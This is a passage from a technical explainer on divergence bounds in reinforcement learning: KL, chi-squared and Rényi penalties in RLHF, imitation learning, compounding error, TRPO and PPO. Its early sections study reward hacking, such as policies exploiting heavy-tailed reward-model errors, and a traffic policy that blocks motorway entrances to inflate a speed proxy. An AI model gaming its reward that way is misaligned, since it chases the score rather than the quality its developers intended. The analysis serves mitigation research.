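The proof moves a small amount of probability to extremely high scores. Suppose the starting model scores above x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1, so that its average score is 1.5. A new policy raises the probability of a score above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand, without changing the relative probabilities of scores above 10,000 or of scores below it. Its average score is 16.5, but its KL from the starting model is only 0.020 and its TV is 0.001. If the policy instead raises the probability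 of a score above a million to one in 100,000, the average is still 16.5 and the KL is 0.0003. The extra points can come entirely from errors in the reward model, in which case the responses are no better than before.

When the scores have light tails, KL limits how much their average can rise. If the probability of a score above x is e^(−x), raising the average by 10 in the same way takes a KL of about 10. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average can rise by at most σ√(2 KL).

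Kwa and colleagues also give a theorem that the KL penalty allows unlimited improvement in true quality if the reward model's error is light-tailed and independent of quality. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the error's tail must be lighter than exponential, as the paper's related theorem on selecting high-scoring responses requires. Suppose the error has an exponential distribution with mean 1 and true quality has a standard normal distribution. The policy with the highest average score for a given KL multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to e^(λ × score), with λ below 1. Its average quality is λ, so quality never rises by more than 1, while the average error grows without limit as λ approaches 1.

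Kwa and colleagues tested whether real scores are heavy-tailed using two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal on random text. The larger model's scores looked roughly normal on text from a chat model but were ambiguous on random text. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. If a policy produced the highest-scoring text from that search 1% of the time, it would have a KL of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in average score. These results suggest that the tested models' scores are light-tailed, but a stronger search could find higher scores, and two small models are weak evidence about others.

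Training may not find the harmful policies even where they exist. A bounded reward rules them out, but clipping the reward can distort the goal. For example, clipping a trading agent's profits can give a huge loss the same reward as a moderate one.

A chi-squared limit rules out the policy in the example above, whose chi-squared divergence is about a million. The starting scores have a variance of 0.75, so a chi-squared divergence of 0.02 limits the rise in the average to 0.12. If the variance were infinite, this bound would fail too.

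*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) extends the idea to Rényi divergences, defined for order α as ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α]/(α − 1). The divergence equals ln(1 + χ²) at order 2 and approaches ln M as the order grows. The paper proves that for any order above 1, a fixed limit on the divergence keeps the average score finite for a class of distributions that includes some heavy-tailed ones. The best policy under a KL limit multiplies probabilities by an exponential of the score, whereas under a Rényi limit it multiplies them by a power of the score, which grows much more slowly.

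### Proxy rewards that agree with the true reward only near the baseline

Chi-squared bounds also give a guarantee when the training reward is only a proxy for the true one. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes that the two rewards have a correlation of r over the states and actions that a base policy visits. In the paper's traffic simulation, the true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, commutes are shorter when average speed is higher, but a policy trained on speed alone makes the cars it controls block motorway entrances so that traffic already on the road can go faster.

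Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. Then the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, proxy − r × true, has a variance of 1 − r² under the base policy. By the chi-squared bound, its average can change by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). It follows that

rise in true reward ≥ (rise in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

Here chi-squared compares how often the two policies visit each state and action. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, if the proxy rises by 0.4, the true reward is guaranteed to rise by at least 0.125. If the proxy rises by less than 0.3, the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement in the true reward.

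Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five environments. For three of these environments, the table shows each method's median true reward over five runs at its best penalty strength.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Glucose control (thousands) | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no further training | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL between action distributions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
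| Chi-squared between state-action visitation distributions | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |

For glucose control, small changes in insulin doses added up to unhealthy glucose levels. The chi-squared penalty on visited states and actions prevented this, but the KL penalty on actions did not. The gain from chi-squared was small in RLHF, and in a simulation of pandemic policy a KL penalty on visited states had a better median result than chi-squared. The choice of penalty strength also relied on the true reward, which developers don't have in practice.

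Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, find the exact worst case over all true rewards with the assumed correlation. A policy's chi-squared divergence limits how far it can move the average of any reward, and the rise in the proxy uses up a known part of that limit. Only the rest can move the unknown part of the true reward, so

rise in true reward ≥ r × d − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − d²),

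where d is the rise in the proxy. With r = 0.8, χ² = 0.25 and d = 0.4, this guarantees a rise of 0.14 instead of 0.125. Policies trained on this bound had better worst-case rewards than those of Laidlaw and colleagues in five environments. Both guarantees need an estimate of r, and neither covers a policy that does things the base policy never does.

Other recent work changes the reward or the training method instead. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model to give low scores where it is unreliable. Policies trained on the original reward model did much better with a KL penalty, while those trained on the pessimistic one did better without it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests replacing the KL penalty entirely with a penalty based on gradients, which are used to update the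 model during training. This worked with reward models of varying accuracy, though a KL penalty with a periodically updated reference model did slightly better with the most accurate reward model. These experimental findings don't bound the value gap.

### Imitation algorithms as ways of minimising a divergence

The choice of divergence also affects what a learner copies from an expert. Ke and colleagues match four choices to training methods:

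- Behaviour cloning minimises KL(expert‖learner). The environment's probabilities cancel and the expert's are fixed, so this amounts to making the expert's recorded actions as likely as possible.
- Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains the learner to fool a classifier that tries to tell it from the expert. This minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL from each of the two distributions to the midpoint between them.
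- DAgger asks the expert what to do in the states that the learner reaches. It minimises an upper limit on the trajectory TV.
- Their own method minimises the reverse KL, KL(learner‖expert).

The adversarial methods use the fact that any f-divergence is the largest value of E_P[T] − E_Q[f*(T)] over functions T of the outcome, where f* is a function that depends only on f. For TV, f*(T) = T and T ranges between −½ and ½, so the formula gives the largest gap in expected reward over all rewards with range 1. A neural network can represent T. *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (2022) lists GAIL as the Jensen–Shannon case and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning as the reverse KL case. *f-GAIL* (2020) learns which f-divergence to use during training.

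If the learner can match the expert exactly, every divergence has the same minimum, and the choice of divergence affects only how easy that minimum is to reach. The choice matters more when the learner can't match the expert exactly (misspecification). In one of Ke and colleagues' tests, an expert picks action a or b with equal probability and never picks c. The learner can always pick a, always pick b, or pick a and b with probability ε each and c otherwise. The table gives the distances for two values of ε, and the lowest value in each row marks the better match.

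| Distance from the expert | Always a | Mixed, ε = 0.1 (c 80% of the time) | Mixed, ε = 0.3 (c 40% of the time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(expert‖learner) | ∞ | 1.61 | 0.51 |
| KL(learner‖expert) | 0.69 | ∞ | ∞ |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.59 | 1.11 | 0.45 |
| TV | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Behaviour cloning selects the mixed policy even when that policy picks c 80% of the time, because always picking a gives zero probability to b, which the expert sometimes picks. Minimising the reverse KL never selects the mixed policy, because the expert never picks c. Minimising any of the other three selects it only when ε is large enough. If c is a crash and a and b are equally good, only the reverse KL is reliably safe. If a task needs both a and b, for example because users want varied answers, always picking a could be the worse choice.

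In a small grid world, training with the reverse KL likewise produced a policy that followed one of the expert's routes, while training with KL or Jensen–Shannon produced one that went through an undesirable square between the routes. On six simulated robot tasks, policies trained with the reverse KL got more reward than those trained with Jensen–Shannon on three tasks and about the same on the others. The experts on the robot tasks had only one way of acting, so these results did not test the main argument. Both methods also needed some of the true reward mixed in to train reliably.

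The reverse KL is also hard to measure. The best T for it depends on the ratio of learner to expert probabilities, which is unbounded, so an accurate estimate can require exponentially many samples. Using a network for T gives only a lower bound on the divergence. Without further assumptions, no finite set of samples can give a finite upper bound, because the learner might still do something the expert never does.

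## How does a small difference at each step grow over an episode?

Trajectory TV is hard to estimate from samples. Per-step TV, the distance between two policies' action distributions in a given state, is much easier to measure because a program with access to both policies can compute it in every state it visits.

Suppose two policies act in the same environment for H steps, and in every state their action distributions have a TV of at most ε and a KL divergence of at most δ. Three bounds then limit the trajectory TV:

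- Hε, from a telescoping sum
- 1 − (1 − ε)^H, from a coupling
- √(Hδ/2), from the chain rule for KL followed by Pinsker's inequality

A state here includes everything the policy can see. For a language model, that is the prompt and all the tokens so far.

### Deriving the three bounds

For the telescoping sum, we compare an expert with a learner through hybrid policies. Hybrid t follows the expert for the first t steps and the learner after that, so hybrid 0 is the learner and hybrid H is the expert. Hybrids t − 1 and t differ only at step t, so the TV between their trajectory distributions is exactly the per-step TV averaged over the states the expert reaches at step t. By the triangle inequality, the trajectory TV between expert and learner is at most the sum of these H averages, each of which is at most ε. Li and colleagues prove the same result by induction, showing that each extra step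 adds at most its average per-step TV.

For the coupling form, we run both policies from the same first state. While their histories match, we draw their two actions from a maximal coupling, so the actions agree with probability at least 1 − ε, and when they agree we give both policies the same next state. The histories stay identical for the whole episode with probability at least (1 − ε)^H, so the trajectory TV is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^H. This bound is never more than Hε, and the two bounds are almost equal when Hε is small.

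For the third bound, the logarithm of the ratio of a trajectory's probabilities under the two policies is a sum with one term per step. Averaging that sum over the expert's trajectories shows that the trajectory KL equals the sum of the per-step KLs, each averaged over the states the expert reaches. This sum is at most Hδ, so by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance between the two trajectory distributions is at most √(Hδ/2).

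Adding up the KL over the H steps and then applying Pinsker's inequality gives a TV bound of √(Hδ/2). Converting each step's KL to TV first and then adding up the steps gives H√(δ/2), which is larger by a factor of √H.

### Mistakes and coin flips

If the expert never makes a mistake and the learner makes one with probability 0.01 at each of 100 steps, like the earlier driver who sometimes sounds the horn, the trajectory TV is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.634, so the coupling form is exact.

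Suppose the expert flips a fair coin at each step and the learner flips a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The per-step TV is again 0.01, but the trajectory TV is only 0.080. The telescoping sum and the coupling form still give bounds of 1 and 0.634. The KL bound is 0.10, because the KL between the two coins is 0.0002.

Many cases fall between these two. Each row of the table gives the probabilities with which the two policies take some action, independently at each of 100 steps. The per-step TV is 0.01 in every row.

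| Expert | Learner | Trajectory TV | KL route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.634 | 0.71 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 10% | 11% | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 51% | 0.080 | 0.10 |

A mistake that the expert never makes identifies the learner immediately. The learner has a 1% chance of making one at each step, so the probability that it has made one grows almost linearly until an earlier mistake becomes likely. A single coin flip gives almost no evidence of which policy produced it, and later flips often favor the other policy. Over 100 flips, the learner gets one more head than the expert on average, but chance alone moves the number of heads by about 5. The average difference grows in proportion to H and the chance variation in proportion to √H, so the evidence grows in proportion to √H. The trajectory TV between the coins takes about 8,200 flips to reach the 0.634 that mistakes reach in 100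 steps.

Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, uses the same pair of examples with a per-step TV of 1/H. The trajectory TV is then above 0.63 for every H in the mistakes example, but at most 1/√H for the nearly fair coins. The paper also proves that when the steps are independent, the trajectory TV is at least 0.1798 times the square root of the sum of the squared per-step TVs, as long as that root is at most 1, so square-root growth is the slowest possible. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2017) had already proved a similar lower bound, with a smaller constant, for independent repetitions of the same choice. Because both kinds of growth occur at the same per-step TV, no formula that uses only the per-step TVs can always be accurate to within a factor smaller than about √H.

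A more accurate formula must account for how each difference arises. In *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026) give every outcome of a step a score, (P − Q)/(P + Q), which is 1 or −1 if only one of the policies can produce the outcome. They prove that, for independent steps, the trajectory TV equals, up to a constant factor, the smaller of 1 and the average of √(sum of squared scores) over trajectories whose steps are each drawn from an equal mixture of P and Q. In the coin example, every flip scores about 0.01 or −0.01, so 100 flips give √(100 × 0.0001) = 0.1, whereas a single mistake that only one policy can make gives at least 1.

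If the two policies take an action with probabilities p and q at each step, their formula becomes

trajectory TV ≈ min{1, H|p − q|, √H |p − q| / √((p + q)(2 − p − q))},

again up to a constant factor. For rare actions, the linear term is the smaller one only while the two policies together take the action less than about half a time per episode on average. Beyond that, the expert's own mistakes start to hide the learner's.

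### Worst-state and average per-step TV

The worst-state TV is the largest per-step TV in any state, and it can be far larger than the average. The two experts from the earlier example turn opposite ways in one state, which comes up in 1 of every 1,000 episodes and only once in each of those. Their worst-state TV is 1, so a bound based on it gives 1. The telescoping sum needs only averages and gives 0.001, which is the true trajectory TV. Li and colleagues use a similar example to prove that no function of the average KL can bound the largest KL.

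The coupling form requires the per-step TV to be at most ε in every state, and it can be false if ε is only an average. Suppose every 100-step drive passes exactly one set of roadworks, at a uniformly random step, and the learner always takes the wrong lane there but otherwise copies the expert. The TV averaged over the expert's states is then 0.01 at each step. The learner goes wrong in every episode, so the trajectory TV is 1. The telescoping sum gives an upper bound of 1, while the coupling form would give 0.634, which is too low.

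The telescoping sum can average over either policy's states, because the hybrids can switch from expert to learner or from learner to expert. For KL(P‖Q), the states must come from P, because the chain rule averages over P's trajectories. A learner trained on an expert's demonstrations can therefore use them for both the average TV and KL(expert‖learner).

The per-step TV averaged over the expert's states can be very different from the average over the learner's states. Suppose a learner drives off the road with probability 0.01 at each step, never returns, and from then on takes no action the expert would take. Averaged over the expert's states, which are all on the road, the per-step TV is 0.01. Averaged over the learner's own states in a 100-step episode, it is 0.37. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) identify this difference as the reason the usual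 theory of supervised learning does not apply to imitation. That theory assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution, but the learner's actions affect which inputs it sees next.

A small per-step TV on states from a third policy does not guarantee a small performance gap. For example, if the data come from a driver who never uses the motorway, the per-step TV on those data can be 0 even if the expert and the learner both use the motorway and drive completely differently there.

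### From trajectory TV to lost reward

If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the return has range R = H. In the mistake example, R × TV bounds the value gap by 100 × 0.634 = 63.4. The true gap depends on how much reward a mistake loses. The table shows three cases, all with an expert that always earns 100.

| What the learner loses | Average loss |
|---|---|
| The reward for the whole episode, if it makes any mistake | 63.4 |
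| All reward from the first mistake onwards | 37.2 |
| A reward of 1 for each mistake | 1.0 |

All three cases have the same per-step TV and the same trajectory TV. In the last case, the learner recovers one step after each mistake, so it loses 1 per mistake, and it makes one mistake per episode on average.

The middle case produces the H² factor in imitation learning. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes this case as the learner's "inability to get back on track". The learner makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and then loses the reward for the remaining H − t + 1 steps. Summing over t gives an expected loss of at most about H²ε/2 when Hε is small. The loss cannot exceed H, so a bound for all ε has the form min{H, H²ε}.

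The same factor appears in the general bound. The reward at step t depends only on the first t steps, and the telescoping sum limits the TV between the two policies' distributions over those steps to tε. The expected rewards at step t therefore differ by at most tε, and adding up all the steps gives

value gap ≤ ε(1 + 2 + … + H) = εH(H + 1)/2.

One factor of H comes from the growing distance between the two policies' trajectory distributions, and the other comes from the number of rewards that this distance can affect. Multiplying the full range of the return, H, by the final trajectory TV, Hε, gives the simpler bound H²ε. This bound is about twice as large because it applies the final distance to the early steps too.

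With H = 100 and ε = 0.01, the simple bound is 100 and the step-by-step bound is 50.5. If ε limits the per-step TV in every state, we can replace tε with 1 − (1 − ε)^t, and the bound falls to 37.2. The loss is exactly 37.2 when all reward stops at the first mistake, so no smaller bound can hold for every environment. If ε is only an average over the expert's states, 50.5 is the best possible bound, because the learner that always goes wrong at the roadworks loses exactly that much if it earns nothing from that point on.

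For the loss to grow with H², several things must be true of the environment:

- A mistake must take the learner to states from which it can't recover, or doesn't.
- The expert must keep earning much more than the learner does in those states.
- Rewards must arrive throughout the episode. With a single pass-or-fail mark at the end, the bound is Hε however bad the mistakes are.
- Hε must be small. Otherwise the learner has already lost most of the reward, and the loss grows only in proportion to H.

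With ε = 0.0001 and a learner that never recovers from a mistake, doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 steps raises the loss from 0.50 to 2.0. If the learner repairs each mistake at the next step, the loss rises only from 0.01 to 0.02. Imitation-learning theory includes a formal parameter for the loss incurred in recovering from a mistake.

These results take ε as given, but in practice it depends on the number of demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell show that H²ε is tight using an example in which the learner makes mistakes at a fixed rate. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning would copy the expert perfectly in that example after a single demonstration.

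The bound grows at a different rate when the expert acts at random. If both policies make small random choices, the KL argument bounds the TV over the first t steps by √(tδ/2), and summing over the steps bounds the value gap by about (2/3) H^(3/2) √(δ/2). For the two coins, with a reward of 1 for each head, this bound is 6.7, while the true gap is 1 because the learner gets one extra head on average.

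### Discounted rewards

Many papers use no fixed horizon and instead multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, counting from t = 0, where the discount factor γ is below 1. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99, and this sum serves as the horizon.

The discounted state visitation distribution gives the state at step t a weight of (1 − γ)γ^t, so that the weights add up to 1. Two policies with a per-step TV of at most ε have taken t actions before they reach that state, so their distributions over it differ by at most tε. Summing with the weights gives

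TV between state visitation distributions ≤ γε/(1 − γ).

The bound also holds if ε is the per-step TV averaged over either policy's discounted visitation distribution. A difference at an early step affects every later state, but this average gives early steps correspondingly more weight.

For the value gap, we also count the action at step t. If each step's reward has a range of r,

value gap ≤ r × (ε + 2γε + 3γ²ε + …) = rε/(1 − γ)².

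With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.001 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bounds are 0.099 on the total variation distance between the visitation distributions and 10 on the value gap. If one mistake ends all reward and the learner never returns to the expert's states, the actual distance and gap are 0.090 and 9.1. If the learner repairs each mistake at the next step, the value gap is only 0.1.

In *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019) apply this bound to a single agent that sees the same environment with different visual details, such as the background colour. They measure how much the agent's action distribution can change for a given change in the image. This sensitivity, multiplied by the largest difference between the images, is an upper bound on the per-step TV in every state. Their rewards lie between −r_max and r_max, a range of 2r_max,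 so the bound is 2r_max ε/(1 − γ)². They also give a tighter version that caps each step's TV at 1. To reduce the sensitivity, they train the agent to represent an image the same way when its colours change. In a car-racing game with random background colours, this agent still drove successfully, while agents that trained directly on the random colours failed to learn.

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, show that if a learner's KL divergence from the expert, averaged over the expert's discounted state visitation distribution, is at most κ, and rewards lie between −B and B, then the value gap is at most 2√2 B√κ/(1 − γ)². They use an environment with a start state and two absorbing states to argue that the 1/(1 − γ)² factor is unavoidable in the worst case.

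The TV bound can be exact. Suppose the expert and learner differ only at the start state, where the expert always chooses an action that leads to a reward of 1 at every step, and the learner has a 0.5 probability of choosing an action that leads to no reward at any step. The start state has weight 1 − γ in the visitation distribution, so with γ = 0.99 the average per-step TV is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The bound on the performance gap is then 0.005/0.01² = 50, which equals the learner's actual loss, half of the 100 that the expert earns.

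In terms of KL, however, the bound of Xu and colleagues is not tight. Applying the chain rule first and Pinsker's inequality last bounds the gap by √2 B√κ/(1 − γ)^(3/2), which is smaller by a factor of 2/√(1 − γ), or 20 when γ = 0.99.

The bound on the performance gap has only one factor of 1/(1 − γ) if we directly measure the distance between the distributions of visited states and actions, because that distance already includes the effects of earlier mistakes. Generative adversarial imitation learning trains the policy to reduce this distance, and Xu and colleagues prove that its value gap grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ) for a given divergence. They don't conclude that it is always better than behaviour cloning. A distance of 0.01 between visitation distributions can be much harder to achieve than a distance of 0.01 between action distributions in the expert's states.

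## How do these bounds guarantee that a policy update helps?

The bounds in the previous section limit how far the return can move in either direction, so they can't show that an update raises it. We also need to know which changes in action increase the return.

### An exact formula for the value gap

Let π be the old policy, π′ the new one and J the expected discounted return. V(s) is the old policy's expected return from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the old policy. The advantage is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and its average over the old policy's actions is zero in every state.

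Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, prove the performance difference lemma:

J(π′) − J(π) = E_π′[A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + …].

The old policy's advantages are averaged over the new policy's trajectories. Equivalently, the value gap is 1/(1 − γ) times the average of these advantages over states from the new policy's discounted state visitation distribution and actions from the new policy.

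The proof uses the fact that A(s_t, a_t) is the average of r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), where r_t is the reward at step t. When we multiply by γ^t and sum over the steps, every V term cancels except the first, which leaves the discounted return minus V(s₀). Under the new policy, this averages to J(π′) − J(π), because the return averages to J(π′) and V(s₀) averages to J(π) when both policies start from the same states. The same proof works for a fixed horizon without discounting.

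The lemma is an identity, so it holds however different the policies are. Suppose the old robot always takes the corridor and the new one crosses the yard with probability 0.1 at each of the two junctions. Crossing has an advantage of −0.3 if the parcel is dry and 0 if it is already wet. The new robot loses 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 on average at the first junction. It reaches the second with a dry parcel 97% of the time, so it loses 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.0291 on average there. The total, 0.0591, matches the direct calculation, 1 − 0.97².

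The lemma also implies the previous section's bound on the value gap, because the new policy's average advantage in any state is at most TV/(1 − γ) when rewards are between 0 and 1.

### The surrogate objective

If the new policy's average advantage is at least zero in every state, the lemma guarantees that the return doesn't fall. Policy iteration switches to the action with the highest advantage in every state, so it never makes a policy worse when the advantages are exact. In practice, developers estimate advantages from the old policy's trajectories. As the lecture slides *Approximate Policy Iteration And Performance Difference Lemma* explain, these estimates can be very wrong in states that only the new policy reaches, and repeated updates can then alternate between policies without improving.

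The surrogate objective uses the old policy's states instead:

L(π′) = J(π) + (1/(1 − γ)) × the average of A(s, a), where s is drawn from the states the old policy visits and a is drawn from the new policy.

We can estimate the surrogate from the old policy's data by weighting each recorded action by π′(a|s)/π(a|s). The surrogate and the true return have the same value and the same gradient at the old policy, so a small enough step that raises one also raises the other. The gradient alone doesn't show how small the step must be.

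For the robot, the surrogate assumes that the parcel is still dry at the second junction, so it predicts a loss of 0.06 instead of the actual 0.0591. The error of 0.0009 is the probability that the parcel is already wet (0.03) times the difference in the new policy's average advantage between a wet and a dry parcel (also 0.03).

In general, let α be the worst-state TV between the policies, A_max the largest absolute advantage, and Ā(s) the new policy's average advantage in state s. The surrogate's error is 1/(1 − γ) times the difference between the average of Ā under the new policy's states and under the old policy's. Two facts limit it:

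- Advantages have a range of at most 2A_max and average zero under the old policy, so Ā(s) lies between −2αA_max and 2αA_max. Its range over states is at most 4αA_max.
- The two state visitation distributions have a TV of at most γα/(1 − γ), as the previous section showed.

Multiplying these together gives the classical trust-region bound, which Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, prove for any pair of policies:

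J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − 4α²γA_max/(1 − γ)².

The first proof in "Trust Region Policy Optimization" runs both policies with the same random numbers, so that they disagree with probability at most α at each step. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first disagreement, so only a second one can cause an error, which is why the penalty is proportional to α². Halving the size of a policy update therefore roughly halves the predicted gain but cuts the penalty to a quarter.

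### How small must the step be?

With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, the penalty is 3.96A_max. The surrogate can rise by at most 2αA_max/(1 − γ) = 2A_max, so the bound can't guarantee improvement for any update of this size. It can do so only if α is below (1 − γ)/(2γ), or about 0.005, which means the new policy may choose a different action from the old one in at most about one step in 200.

A small example shows how much of this caution is necessary. A robot starts in a room with a button that the old policy never presses. The first press earns 1 and moves the robot permanently to a second room, where every press earns −1. The new policy presses with probability α at each step in both rooms. The old policy never leaves the first room, so the surrogate counts only presses in that room, which earn 1. The table uses γ = 0.99.

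| α | Gain predicted by the surrogate | True value gap | Classical lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.005 | −2.96 |
| 0.02 | 2.00 | −0.66 | −13.8 |

At α = 0.02, the surrogate predicts a gain of 2, but the return falls. The true gain is largest at α ≈ 0.004, where it is 0.17. The classical bound is largest at α ≈ 0.0013, where it guarantees a gain of 0.06. In this example, the step that maximizes the bound is about a third the size of the step that maximizes the true gain.

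*Fibration Policy Optimization* (Li, Tsu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same value, (1 − γ)/(8γ), as the general radius of the region in which the classical theory guarantees improvement. The radius shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, which matters for language models because their training usually doesn't discount rewards (γ = 1).

Kakade and Langford's earlier bound is exact in the button example. It covers updates that follow the old policy with probability 1 − α and a second policy with probability α, here one that always presses. The penalty is

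2α²γε/((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − α))),

where ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the second policy's average advantage. Kakade and Langford state that a two-state example makes their bound exact for every α but don't give it. The button example is one.

Conservative policy iteration uses the bound to set α. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99, and the second policy's average advantage, multiplied by 1 − γ to put it on a per-step scale, is 0.1, then the algorithm sets α to 0.00025. This guarantees a rise of 0.00125 in average reward per step. With high probability, the algorithm improves the policy at every update and stops after at most 72/η² updates, where η is the error allowed in finding the second policy. When η is 0.1, the limit is 7,200 updates.

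### From the theoretical penalty to a KL constraint

Schulman and colleagues use TV² ≤ KL to restate the bound in terms of KL divergence. The penalty becomes C times the largest KL in any state, where C = 4γA_max/(1 − γ)². Maximising the surrogate minus this penalty never lowers the return. This objective equals J(π) at the old policy π, so its maximum is at least J(π). Because the objective is a lower bound on the true return, the new policy's return is at least that maximum.

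With γ = 0.99, C is 39,600A_max, and the paper says that it "leads to prohibitively small steps". Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the practical algorithm, departs from the theory in three ways:

- It replaces the penalty with a limit, δ, on the KL.
- It limits the average KL over the states that the old policy visited, because a constraint on every state is impractical.
- It uses estimated advantages and ignores their errors.

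The experiments used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. If the KL were 0.01 in every state, the theoretical penalty would be 396A_max. By Pinsker's inequality, the per-step TV is at most 0.071, so the surrogate could rise by at most 14A_max. The penalty is 28 times the largest possible gain. Using Pinsker's inequality in the penalty too would halve it, but it would still be far too large to guarantee improvement.

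TRPO nevertheless found good gaits for simulated swimming, hopping and walking robots, with δ = 0.01 throughout. A method with a fixed penalty coefficient did well on the two easier problems, but its hopping and walking robots made no forward progress, even after the researchers tuned the step size. Only a cart-pole balancing task was small enough to test the worst-state constraint, and there the version with that constraint learned somewhat more slowly than the one with average KL. These results support limiting the KL at each update, but the theorem doesn't explain why 0.01 is a good limit. TRPO also checks that the surrogate improves before accepting a step, and without this check it occasionally took steps that ruined the policy.

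### Averaging the divergence over visited states

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, narrow the gap between the theorem and the algorithm with a bound that uses the average TV over the old policy's states:

J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − (2γε/(1 − γ)²) × average TV.

Here ε is the largest absolute value of Ā(s) in any state. As before, the proof multiplies a limit on the shift in visited states, which comes from the average TV, by the range of Ā, which is at most 2ε. Since ε is at most 2αA_max and the average TV is at most α, this bound is never weaker than the classical one. In the button example with α = 0.002, it guarantees a gain of 0.12, while the classical bound guarantees 0.04 and the true gap is 0.13.

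The bound also limits the harm that a TRPO-style step can do. Such a step never lowers the surrogate, because the algorithm could always keep the old policy. So if the average KL is at most δ, Pinsker's inequality gives

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ −√(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)².

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound allows the return to fall by up to 1,400ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return never exceeds 100, so the bound gives no information once ε is above about 0.07. ε is also hard to measure because it is a maximum over all states, including ones the old policy never visits. *Align and Filter* (2026), a paper on training with data from several parallel copies of a policy, still gives this difficulty as the reason for using an approximation.

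Achiam and colleagues use the bound to train robots under safety limits. They treat each kind of harm as a cost with its own advantages and require the surrogate for the expected cost to stay below a limit. The true cost can exceed the limit by up to √(2δ)γε_c/(1 − γ)², where ε_c is the cost version of ε. If the limit is 10 and ε_c is 0.01, the guarantee keeps the expected cost below 24. They also considered an update with penalties large enough to guarantee every step, but rejected it because its steps would be too small.

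### What clipping does and does not enforce

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) drops the constraint and changes the objective instead. Let r = π′(a|s)/π(a|s) for a recorded action. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) replaces the surrogate's r × A with

min(r × A, clip(r) × A),

where clip(r) moves r to the nearest point between 1 − c and 1 + c. With c = 0.2, making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely earns no further credit, and neither does making a bad action less than 0.8 times as likely. If r moves in the wrong direction, the minimum keeps the full loss.

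Since the average of |r − 1| under the old policy is twice the per-step TV, keeping every ratio r between 0.8 and 1.2 would keep the TV at or below 0.1 in every state. But clipping only removes the incentive to move a ratio further outside this range and does not push it back in.

Suppose the old policy takes a good action with probability 0.1 and a bad one with probability 0.9, and their advantages are 0.9 and −0.1. The clipped objective rises with the good action's probability until that probability reaches 0.28, where the bad action's ratio falls to 0.8. At that point the good action's ratio is 2.8 and the TV is 0.18. The objective is flat from 0.28 to 1, so a policy that always takes the good action, at a TV of 0.9, scores the same as one that takes it 28% of the time. Because a neural network shares parameters across states, training on other states can easily move the policy along this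 flat stretch.

In *PPO in the Fisher–Rao geometry*, Lascu, Šiška and Szpruch (2025) point out that the clipped objective is a lower bound on the surrogate but not, in general, on the true return, so raising it doesn't guarantee that the return will improve. They also cite experiments in which PPO's probability ratios left the intended range.

In Li, Tsu and colleagues' exact version of clipping, each recorded action's clipping range is the TV budget for its state minus what the other recorded actions in that state have already used. They prove that maximising this clipped objective gives the same update as a sample-based TRPO with a TV limit, under standard assumptions about the network. PPO clips each action separately, so its actions don't share a budget. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) keeps PPO's simple training procedure but controls the ratios with a chi-squared penalty.

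### Averaging the squared TV

The bound of Achiam and colleagues averages the TV but still depends on the worst state through ε. Lascu and colleagues replace both factors with averages of TV². An early version of their theorem averaged TV² only over the old policy's states, but such a bound can't hold in general.

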